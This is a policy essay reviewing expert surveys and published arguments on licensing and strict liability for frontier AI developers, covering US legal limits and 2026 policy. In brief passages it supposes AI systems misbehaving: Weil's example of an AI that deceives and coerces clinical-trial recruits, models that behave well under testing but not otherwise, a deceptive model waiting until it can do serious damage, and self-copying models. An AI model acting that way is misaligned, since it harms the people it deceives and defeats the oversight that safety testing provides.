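Researchers have asked experts about audits and compute thresholds by name, but there is much less evidence on licensing and liability. Several broader studies cover expert opinion on AI regulation, but none of their published results shows how many experts favour licensing or strict liability for frontier developers. Some questions come close, but they asked respondents to judge something other than licensing or strict liability itself.

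### A panel of European policy experts

The question closest to licensing comes from a Policy Delphi. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer an anonymous questionnaire, see how the group answered, and can revise their answers over several rounds, usually with the aim of reaching agreement. A Policy Delphi also uses rounds, but to bring out disagreements. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran one on the future of AI governance in Europe, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire in April and May 2024, and 19 answered the second in May and June. Twelve people answered both, so the panel had 29 members.

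Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second worked in industry. The panel therefore nearly fits the definition of independent experts, although five respondents in each round were policymakers rather than scholars.

Ojanen and colleagues departed from the usual Delphi method by letting new people join in the second round and sharing only general findings from the first. Nobody had to reconsider an earlier answer, so the study cannot show which opinions people keep after seeing what others think. It is better read as two small surveys with written comments.

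Four of the statements concern licensing, liability, compute thresholds or audits. The figures for the last one are calculated from the reported mean, standard deviation and number of answers.

| Statement | In favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe restrictions on larger and more capable models, for safety reasons, would be desirable | 48% | 29% | 24% |
| The EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation | 10% | 10% | 80% |
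| The EU should regulate AI infrastructure, computing power and chips | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| The EU should mainly update existing laws instead of passing new AI-specific ones | 63% | 21% | 16% |

The statement about severe restrictions is the closest to licensing. Of the 21 people who rated it, ten called such restrictions desirable or very desirable and five called them undesirable. But a ban or a pause would also be a severe restriction. And an expert who wanted every large model to have a permit, but expected most developers to get one, could reasonably have called severe restrictions undesirable.

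To limit the power of the largest AI companies, some panel members suggested high regulatory standards like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs before companies can sell them. But Guha and colleagues worried that some regulatory proposals would favour those same companies. So people who agree that market power is the problem may disagree about whether strict approval rules would reduce it.

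The evidence on liability is weaker still. The second questionnaire mentioned it only by citing the proposed AI Liability Directive as an example of a new law that the EU might pass instead of updating old ones. Twelve of 19 respondents preferred to concentrate on existing laws and three disagreed. That preference doesn't imply opposition to AI liability rules, since legislators can also extend existing liability rules to AI. Ojanen and colleagues concluded that respondents still saw the directive, or something like it, as an important addition. In the first round, only two of 22 respondents had put unclear liability for harm from general-purpose AI among the three biggest gaps in the EU's approach, while 12 chose the concentration of power in the largest American companies. Respondents could choose only three gaps, so those who left out liability were not necessarily against liability rules.

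The result on self-regulation is much clearer. One respondent called self-regulation "wholly unsuitable" in a competitive market, and complained that developers in the UK had not given early access for testing despite promising to. A company that wants voluntary codes instead of legislation would find little support on this panel. But rejecting self-regulation doesn't commit an expert to any of the four instruments. Many of these respondents also wanted stricter antitrust enforcement, which isn't one of the four.

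The statement on computing power concerns hardware, so an expert could agree with it and still reject compute thresholds, or the reverse.

Ojanen and colleagues reported no consensus on regulating hardware but a low level of consensus on updating existing laws, although 11 people agreed with the first and 12 with the second. The labels differ because the team measured consensus by the most popular pair of neighbouring answers, which can include "neutral". By this measure there was a "high" consensus (82%) that severe restrictions on models were "neutral to unlikely", though half of the people in that group had chosen neutral. With about 20 respondents, one person's answer also shifts a result by about five percentage points, so the counts are more informative than the labels.

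The panel agreed more about enforcement. Of 18 respondents, 12 thought adequate resources for regulators were very important for keeping the EU's AI rules up to date, and 3 thought they were somewhat important. Ojanen and colleagues concluded that the rules' success would depend more on implementation than on technical details. An expert's support for licensing may likewise depend on how well funded the agency would be.

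### Larger surveys of AI researchers

Two much larger surveys included people who build AI systems as well as people who study policy. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed in June and July 2024 to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. The analysis covers 4,260 responses, about 4% of those contacted. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector.

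Two thirds of respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for the systems' real-world impacts. This is the most relevant large-scale evidence on liability, but it is only loosely related. Respondents might have meant moral blame, professional discipline or a duty to pay damages. "People who create AI systems" could mean individual engineers or the company that employs them. Even respondents who had damages in mind could be split between strict liability and negligence. The paper reports no results on licensing, compute thresholds or audits.

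O'Donovan and colleagues do report one result on a rule that would cost AI companies a lot of money. They found that 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers thought companies should train on text and images only with the creator's explicit permission, which was not a significant difference. In the thresholds survey, by contrast, private-sector respondents were noticeably less supportive than others of using compute to select models for scrutiny. The training-data result shows that people who work for companies don't always take the side that would save companies money, although "industry" in that survey includes many firms that don't train large models.

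For the other large survey, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, questioned 1,013 US-based authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences between August and October 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Another 21% were unsure, so at most about 23% worried more about excessive regulation.

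That 23% is a rough upper limit on the share of these experts who would agree with a company's general complaint about overregulation. It is weak evidence about complaints against a particular rule, because an expert can fear that Congress will do too little and still think a given licensing bill would be a mistake.

In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the same report, McClain and colleagues found that 53% of Pew's experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Since 56% were more worried about too little regulation than too much, at least 9% held both views. These experts might prefer liability, which depends less on a skilled agency, but Pew's researchers did not ask them about this.

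The chapter also reports that 60% of experts in universities lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate. So when companies argue that a licensing agency would not be competent enough to judge their models, academics seem to share that doubt. But academics are much less likely than experts in companies to accept the argument that companies can be trusted to manage the risks themselves.

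Both comparisons describe opinion in 2024. Pew finished its survey before that year's presidential election, and trust in the federal government may have changed a good deal under the new administration.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely used annual summary of AI data, includes Pew's expert answers on jobs, the economy and medical care, but its section on regulation covers only the general public. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states, 41% of Americans expected federal regulation not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far. Public opinion matters to legislators, but it doesn't show how experts think a rule should be designed.

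### Whether respondents share the companies' view of the risk

A company's objections should be compared with the views of experts who share its stated view of the danger, but few people in the broad surveys put catastrophe first. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something similarly catastrophic. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). On the European panel, five of 22 people put the safety and security of advanced systems among the three main risks to democratic societies.

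The 3% figure comes from a question that allowed only one main worry, so it would leave out a researcher who thought extinction fairly likely but deepfakes more pressing. O'Donovan and colleagues counted related worries separately, such as keeping AI aligned with human values (4%) and the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2%). They could assign several codes to one answer, so these shares may overlap.

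Even so, the average respondent in these surveys was probably thinking about a different problem than the one frontier safety bills address. Somebody who worries mostly about biased hiring software has little reason to want permits for large training runs. To use such surveys, we would need the answers on regulation broken down by how seriously respondents take catastrophic risk. Neither O'Donovan's team nor McClain's reports that breakdown.

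An older survey, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, looks more suitable. In October and November 2022, the think tank contacted 229 people who knew about "longtermist" AI governance, a field concerned with AI's effects on humanity's long-run future, and received 107 replies. Respondents estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, described how they thought humanity could manage the technology safely, and rated 53 "intermediate goals", which were more specific than "reduce the risk of accidents" but broader than a single project.

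The results are not public. Rethink Priorities offers a summary on request, under rules about sharing it. The public announcement does not list the goals, so an outsider can't tell whether licensing or liability was among them. Respondents also rated how they would feel about funding going to each goal, which would naturally interest Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that commissioned the work. A person might strongly favour licensing and still think donors should spend their money elsewhere.

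The survey is also old. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities announcement on the forum LessWrong, who apparently worked on the survey, noted that it predates ChatGPT and that readers may notice odd omissions. In late 2022 few legislatures were considering rules for frontier models, so respondents would have had little reason to think about the details of a permit or an audit.

### How joint reports handle disagreement

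A joint report needs a text that all its writers can accept, whereas a survey only has to count opinions. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, partly avoids this problem by making no policy recommendations. Its 2025 edition involved 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the United Nations, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Rishi Bommasani, who wrote that paper and helped write the report, describes the report's main job as gathering evidence. It can record where scientists already agree, but it isn't a process for resolving their disagreements.

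The 2025 edition, for example, found broad agreement that open models should be judged by their "marginal" risk, meaning the danger they add to what already exists. Experts still disagreed about how large that added danger was. A company that opposes restrictions on open models and a critic who supports them could both accept the report's wording.

Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to go further and try to build consensus. He proposes, among other things, a debate on a disputed topic, with researchers surveyed before and after. The surveys would give evidence of whether people change their minds when they hear the other side, which the European panel did not provide. If an objection to compute thresholds lost most of its support after a good debate, a company that kept repeating it would look less sincere, or at least less well informed.

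His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists reach conclusions by discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and they may set out competing interpretations. The IPCC also attaches comments from dissenting writers and reviewers. A record like this would be more useful than a survey average for judging a company's objection, because it would show what the dissenters thought and why.

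Bommasani acknowledges criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus favours expected outcomes, on which scientists can agree, and may leave out or play down extreme possibilities. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus text on AI could therefore be vaguest about the dangers that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

Bommasani also answers the objection that AI researchers are too divided to agree on anything important. He argues that climate scientists disagreed sharply too, and that people with opposed views can still agree on better ways to measure something. His argument is plausible for measurement but less convincing for forecasts, because much of the disagreement about AI is about systems nobody has built yet, and researchers can't settle it by collecting more data on current models.

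Industry influence is another concern, because NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding and the industry is well represented among its attendees and leaders. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this through conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for peer review. But those rules mainly cover ties between particular people, and a finding about compute thresholds would affect every large developer at once.

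The process he proposes would not settle questions of licensing or liability. He suggests starting with which tests of AI models scientists should trust and how to design thresholds, because both depend on technical expertise. He sets aside whether it is good to regulate AI now, since that depends on broader ideological views. NeurIPS might eventually tell a legislature which measures best predict that a model is dangerous, but the legislature would still have to decide how much testing a developer should pay for.

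## The published arguments for and against licensing

The surveys don't make clear how many experts favour licensing, but scholars have published arguments for and against it since 2023. Their arguments show which objections depend on how likely a catastrophe is and which would apply even if everyone agreed about the danger.

### How a licence would work

A licensing law has to specify what triggers the duty to apply, who applies and for what, what evidence applicants must submit, how the regulator decides, and when it can revoke the licence.

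The simplest trigger for licensing is a compute threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested starting with a very high one, but conceded that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to put into law. A legislature could instead use a capability threshold, such as a score on a test of hacking skill.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) described three points at which a regulator could require a licence: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, used Microsoft and OpenAI as his example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres in which OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would need one licence to train a particular model and another to offer it to customers. A legislature could instead require only the deployment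 licence, but refuse it to developers who had trained their models carelessly.

Before a training run, Anderljung and colleagues would ask for evidence mostly about the developer: whether its security could stop someone stealing the model, whether it kept a register of safety incidents, and whether it had assessed the run's risks. Before deployment, they would ask for evidence about the model itself. The developer would test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, and for whether it reliably did what its users and developer intended. Outside experts would check the results.

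A licensing decision could have more outcomes than yes or no. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four levels of assessed risk, with an example of each. They meant the scheme as a safety standard for developers, but a licensing authority could apply it too.

| Assessed risk | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
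| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that summarises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on giving the model's weights to high-risk parties, and careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps develop vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict pathogens that evade them | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
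| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, and perhaps deletion |

A regulator would also need to revisit its decision, because users discover new capabilities after release. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and to tighten their safeguards if the results got worse. A regulator could revoke the licence of a developer that refused, as banking supervisors can. Revoking a licence can cut off access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not to one whose weights people have already downloaded, so a licensing authority would probably have to be much stricter about open models from the start.

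### The case for asking permission first

Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three features of frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the capabilities can spread quickly through theft, open release or imitation. If an authority can only punish violations, it acts after the fact, when the capability may already be out of anyone's control.

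These features also led them to consider licences for training. A thief can take a model before its release, and a company may use a model heavily internally without selling it.

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece from autumn 2026, makes a more general version of the argument. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could after an existential catastrophe, so the writer concluded that only regulation beforehand would work. This is a good argument for some kind of advance control, but it doesn't show that the control should be a licence, because a government's power to halt a dangerous model also works in advance.

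Anderljung and colleagues took catastrophic risk seriously but supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified, and they wanted governments to invest first in safety standards and in staff who understood the technology. An expert who opposed a licensing bill in 2023 could therefore have agreed with nearly everything in the paper.

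The paper is also a poor guide to what independent experts think. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, and one each with Microsoft and Cohere For AI. A ninth worked on it while contracting for OpenAI. Guha and colleagues, who criticised the proposal, attributed it to "OpenAI researchers", which overlooks the other authors. According to a note on the first page, being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim, so the paper doesn't show how many of the 24 favoured licensing.

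Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, later went further in a personal reply to the paper's critics. He wrote that something like licensing or pre-approval seemed necessary for deployments, and ideally for decisions to train particularly risky models. He would support this with checks at cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. A provider might have to confirm that anyone buying more than a set amount of computation held the right licence, or was not using it to train a model above a certain size. He was unsure about many details, partly because the requirements that a licence would enforce were still so undeveloped.

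Anderljung also explained why the paper was milder than his own views. He said that texts with many co-authors on a contentious subject often end up with weaker recommendations, and he thought the breadth of the coalition justified this. He added that loud calls from industry for burdensome regulation could backfire, because people might suspect companies of ulterior motives. If he is right, a jointly signed paper may understate what some of its signatories want, and a company that keeps quiet about licensing may not oppose it.

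### Enforcement and the concentration of power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject licensing outright. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that malicious developers would train models without a licence. To catch them, governments would have to monitor data centres, and the monitoring would have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper.

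They pointed out that between 2012 and 2019 the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44, or by half about every 15 months. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $10 million a little over four years later, and many more groups could afford it. They concluded that licensing would delay the spread of such models by a few years at most.

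Narayanan and Kapoor also estimated that someone could train Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, for less than $1 million. Falcon's developers used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices Narayanan and Kapoor quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million before any bulk discount. Their estimate is near the low end of this range, but a small company could afford even the high end.

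Cloud checks would answer part of this objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor were describing the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, whereas a licensing authority might care mainly about the newest capabilities. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar of drug regulation, and Carson Ezell noted that the cost of the computation behind a frontier model was rising quickly, and that data-centre operators might notice such large runs even if the developer did not disclose them. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that licensing only the most powerful models was "perhaps" more feasible, but they still thought that enforcing it without everyone's cooperation would take extraordinary government powers.

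The reply is weaker for developers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell expected some laboratories to move to countries with looser rules and thought international coordination would matter far more for AI than for medicines. A deployment licence would be easier to enforce than a training licence, because a company can hardly hide a product it sells to millions of people.

Someone who expects AI to help terrorists make pathogens soon might highly value a delay of a few years, because laboratories and vaccine makers could use the time to prepare. Someone who thinks the danger is remote would see mostly drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor took no explicit position on catastrophic risk in the essay. They expected licensing to worsen five risks: shared security flaws, job applicants rejected everywhere by the same model, company control over acceptable speech, influence on public opinion, and regulatory capture,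 in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. Their disagreement with Anderljung may therefore be partly about which risks matter most.

All five follow from their prediction that licensing would leave a handful of companies controlling the best models. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies and support for smaller developers. Subsidies might cover the cost of complying, but they would not stop large companies from having more influence over the regulator.

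Carpenter and Ezell suspected that approval systems work better when an industry has only a few large firms, because the regulator can keep track of them and the firms can afford to comply. If so, breaking up the concentration that worries Narayanan and Kapoor would make a licence easier to evade.

The objection that licensing entrenches incumbents is awkward for a leading AI company to repeat, because if the objection is right, the company should gain from licensing. Opposing licensing anyway might be a sign of sincerity. But the company might also expect licensing to hurt it more than the burden on its rivals would help it, and have chosen a more attractive reason to give in public.

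### Standards and expertise

Guha and colleagues argued that a regulator can refuse a licence fairly only if it knows what a good application looks like, a problem that would remain even if every developer applied. Car regulators crash vehicles in ways that resemble real accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate, and nobody knows all its uses when a developer finishes training it.

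Developers also update models after release to fix bugs and adapt to new conditions. Because an update can alter a model's behaviour, the regulator would have to decide which updates require a new licence. Requiring one too often would delay safety fixes, but with too few reviews, a model could come to behave differently from the version that was licensed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022, and it has begun to explore letting manufacturers agree certain future changes with it in advance. But a device that reads scans performs one task, and Guha and colleagues doubted that the approach would suit frontier models. They also questioned whether the government could hire and keep enough technical staff, and whether a single AI agency would duplicate the work of agencies that already know their sectors.

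Smith accepted most of these facts but drew a different conclusion. He described the testing of AI as a science in its infancy and admitted that the federal government lacked expertise in machine learning. He thought this made rigorous testing more important, and he proposed making licences depend on regular evaluations while governments invested in better ones. He considered the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy (which can draw on its national laboratories) or a new body as the licensing agency. He took seriously the risk of catastrophic misuse and even the possibility of models copying themselves, so he had more reason than Guha's team to accept an imperfect test.

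A narrower licence would also avoid some of the difficulty. An examiner need not foresee every use of a model to test whether it can help someone make nerve gas. Unknown uses are a more serious problem for a licence that is also meant to ensure fairness, accuracy and privacy, and Guha and colleagues were also considering proposals for such wider licences.

Developers have sometimes applied such criteria to themselves. Guha and colleagues noted that in 2023 Anthropic committed not to deploy models that showed potential for catastrophic misuse, and compared its policy to safety testing in the car and aviation industries. They thought that commitment could easily become a licensing regime. A company that uses its own tests to decide on release can't very convincingly claim that no usable tests exist. It could still argue that a government agency would apply such tests slowly or badly.

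Guha and colleagues were sceptical about the danger. They opened their essay with the alarm about synthetic biology in 2010, when commentators feared that amateurs would build viruses, and found the debate about AI uncannily similar. But their points about updates and staffing don't depend on that scepticism. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Ben Lorica, a technology writer who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, raised a similar question about a rule that developers must evaluate internal models before using them to build successors. He found the rule more practical than a ban on superintelligence, but asked who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough.

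### Whether drug approval is the right model

People who favour licensing often compare it to drug approval. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, wants AI companies to prove to a federal regulator that their systems are safe, as drug makers must, according to Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*. An analyst quoted in the same report objected that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while an AI model is made obsolete by a new generation in six months. Guha and colleagues put the median review time for standard drug applications in 2018 at 10.1 months, so by the analyst's estimate, the review alone would take longer than the model's useful life.

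Carpenter and Ezell examined the comparison in more depth. They defined approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests before taking some further step, such as selling a product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The required tests and the regulator's power to refuse strengthen each other. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator demands more evidence than they need to convince themselves. Drug companies also earn much of their profit from new products, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Frontier developers release new models often, which suggests they would have the same reason.

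The system depends on conditions that Carpenter and Ezell doubted AI meets. A regulator must be able to define the product. A drug's molecule stays the same, but a customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which may change how dangerous it is. The regulator must also know who is developing and testing what. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, funders and outside statisticians, whereas AI developers do much of their testing privately and document it inconsistently.

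The hardest condition to meet is knowing the possible harms and how often they occur. Drug regulators know many of the harms a drug can cause, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each occurs. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, a statistician can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, seeing no cases in *n* independent trials gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the rate. To show in the same way that an AI system will fail in some catastrophic way less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million independent trials without a failure, under conditions that match real use.

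AI testers rarely have such conditions. A model might behave well because its training taught it to do so during tests. Carpenter and Ezell distinguished "Knightian" uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but not assign probabilities to them, from a deeper ambiguity in which they cannot list the outcomes. They compared attempts to make AI models misbehave with financial stress tests. Before the 2008 crisis, examiners ran these tests but did not imagine a large enough fall in house prices.

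Anderljung and colleagues had also compared licensing with systems other than drug approval. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under restrictions. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. Neither system depends on a large trial to establish how often disasters occur. An AI licence of that kind would control who does the work and under what precautions, which would reduce the problem of measuring the risk. The regulator would still have to define the activity and detect anyone doing it without a licence.

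Carpenter and Ezell did not think the obstacles were permanent. They recommended learning from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, while researchers improved the tests. American drug law developed similarly. In 1906 Congress let officials act against drugs already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s, and did not require firms to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Regulators also learned to use early measurements, such as tumour growth, as substitutes for the outcomes patients care about. AI has no accepted measurements of this kind for catastrophic risk, which Carpenter and Ezell thought was perhaps the greatest obstacle.

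They also saw a weakness in their own advice. Drug law took decades to develop, partly in response to crises, but the worst AI disaster might leave a society unable to learn from it, which could justify stricter rules at the outset. Their project had funding from Open Philanthropy, which also commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey, and they treated catastrophic risk as a serious possibility. Their doubts are therefore more relevant than those of Guha and colleagues to a company that warns of catastrophe and opposes licensing. But they concluded that the conditions for licensing might not exist yet, so they give little support to a company that rules it out for good.

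### Constitutional limits in the United States

Smith discussed which agency should grant licences, but not whether the Constitution would allow licensing. The main difficulty is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts presume that a prior restraint, a rule that requires permission before publication, is unconstitutional. Requiring a licence to release a model could be a prior restraint if publishing a model counts as speech.

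Courts have faced a similar question about software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged federal rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption code online. A panel of appeals judges sided with him in 1999. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the judges ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

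Other rulings favour the regulator. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A model's weights are billions of numbers that people run rather than read, so a judge might well treat them like the DVD program. The objection therefore seems strongest against a licence to publish research or open models, and weaker against a licence to train a model or sell access to it, which looks more like ordinary business regulation.

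Careful drafting can reduce the problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing scheme and said such a scheme would need a quick decision, prompt court review, and a censor who has to justify a refusal. Judges also distrust licensing laws that let officials refuse for any reason. Vague criteria give officials that freedom, so the lack of agreed standards is a legal problem as well as a technical one.

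Congress would also probably have to pass a new statute to create the licence. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency makes rules of vast economic and political significance, so an agency that claimed a licensing power under an old statute would probably lose in court. Smith thought speed might be a licensing body's most important attribute, and legislators would want to give it wide discretion so that it could keep up. The wider the discretion, the more carefully Congress would have to spell it out, as the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill does for its adjustable compute threshold.

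Someone can make these arguments without doubting catastrophic risk, although a court would consider how serious the danger was before upholding a limit on speech. A company that raises them could easily be sincere. A good test of its sincerity would be whether it accepts a redrafted bill with clear criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal, since those changes address much of the constitutional complaint.

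### Pre-approval in US policy in 2026

The federal government came close to advance review of AI models in 2026 but did not adopt licensing. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed agencies to set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

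The order thus has a trigger and a period for examining evidence, but the government gains no power to refuse and has no licence to revoke. Another clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new AI models. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, read the clause as forbidding an "FDA for AI", a comparison that some officials had made earlier in the year. The clause's wording is narrower, because it stops agencies from treating this section as permission to create a licence but doesn't prevent Congress from passing a licensing law.

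The voluntary design may still have some of a licence's effects. Mondaq's legal commentary *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) said the order appeared intended to promote a result similar to mandatory approval. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed the government 90 days. A developer that wants government contracts, or fears blame after an attack, might find it hard to decline. But a careless developer can decline, and supporters of licensing want a mandatory rule most for developers like that.

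A month later Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, said that the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Other designs remained under discussion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, raised the possibility that industry and the administration would agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA registers brokers before they can deal with the public, so an AI version might or might not include something close to a licence for developers.

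Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted mandatory government review of the most advanced models and said third-party audits alone were not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter. Its writer was more worried about the number of reviewers. If only three firms qualified to inspect models and each appointment took nine months, the delay would amount to a ban even if no official refused permission.

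## The published arguments for and against liability

Unlike licensing, liability leaves the developer to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He named four factors that determine which works better: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it in full, how likely victims are to sue, and how much each system costs to run.

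Liability suits frontier AI because a developer usually knows its model better than any agency does. It also costs less to run than regulation, since courts act only after an accident, while an agency has to check careful and careless developers alike. The chance that a developer will escape payment favours regulation. If victims of a $40 million accident could trace it to the model only one time in four, the developer would expect to pay $10 million and would have too little reason to prevent the accident.

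Shavell also saw a need for regulation. The working-paper version (Shavell 1983) says the law ought to constrain directly, in important ways, activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators misjudge risks and companies don't expect to pay for all the harm they do. Scholars of AI liability therefore argue mostly about how much of the risk liability can control.

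### Harms larger than the developer

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so removing the risk is worthwhile for society at any cost below that. A developer with $500 billion in assets can lose no more than those assets, so its expected loss is $50 million, or 5% of the expected harm. It would pay $40 million to remove the risk but not $200 million, even though spending $200 million would prevent $1 billion in expected harm.

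A company in this position is "judgment-proof", which means it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully, so it takes too little care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) raised this problem for frontier AI in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. (Tort law is the law under which victims sue for harm.) They added that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair or socially undesirable.

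The objection does not apply to accidents whose damages the developer can afford to pay, so its force depends on how much of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes. Weil, the leading advocate of liability, estimates in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of it comes from events that would cause more harm than anyone could compensate.

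### Damages for near-misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants strict liability for frontier developers, meaning they would have to pay for harm their AI causes even if they had been careful. American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

Under strict liability alone, the developer in the example would still face only 5% of the expected harm. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting the rest earlier, while the developer can still pay. When an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

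Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when honest recruitment fails, deceives and coerces people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, doing $100,000 in harm to each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would have done $1 trillion in harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

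How well this works depends on how often a dangerous model causes a small accident, or near-miss, before a catastrophe. The developer in the earlier example should face an expected cost of $1 billion. If a near-miss were certain, an award of $1 billion would be enough. If only one risky release in ten led to a near-miss, the award would have to be $10 billion. If fewer than one in 500 did, the award would exceed the developer's $500 billion, and it could not pay in full. For this developer, a near-miss has to be at least 20 times as likely as the catastrophe.

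Weil accepts that his liability plan fails if warning shots, meaning smaller harms that come before a catastrophe, are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to think they are. Someone who expects a deceptive model to behave well until it can do serious damage would disagree. The two could disagree about whether liability can prevent a catastrophe even if they agreed on how bad it would be.

Weil conceded in an online comment that a developer might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the larger danger. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. A jury would then have to assess those precautions as well as the probability of catastrophe.

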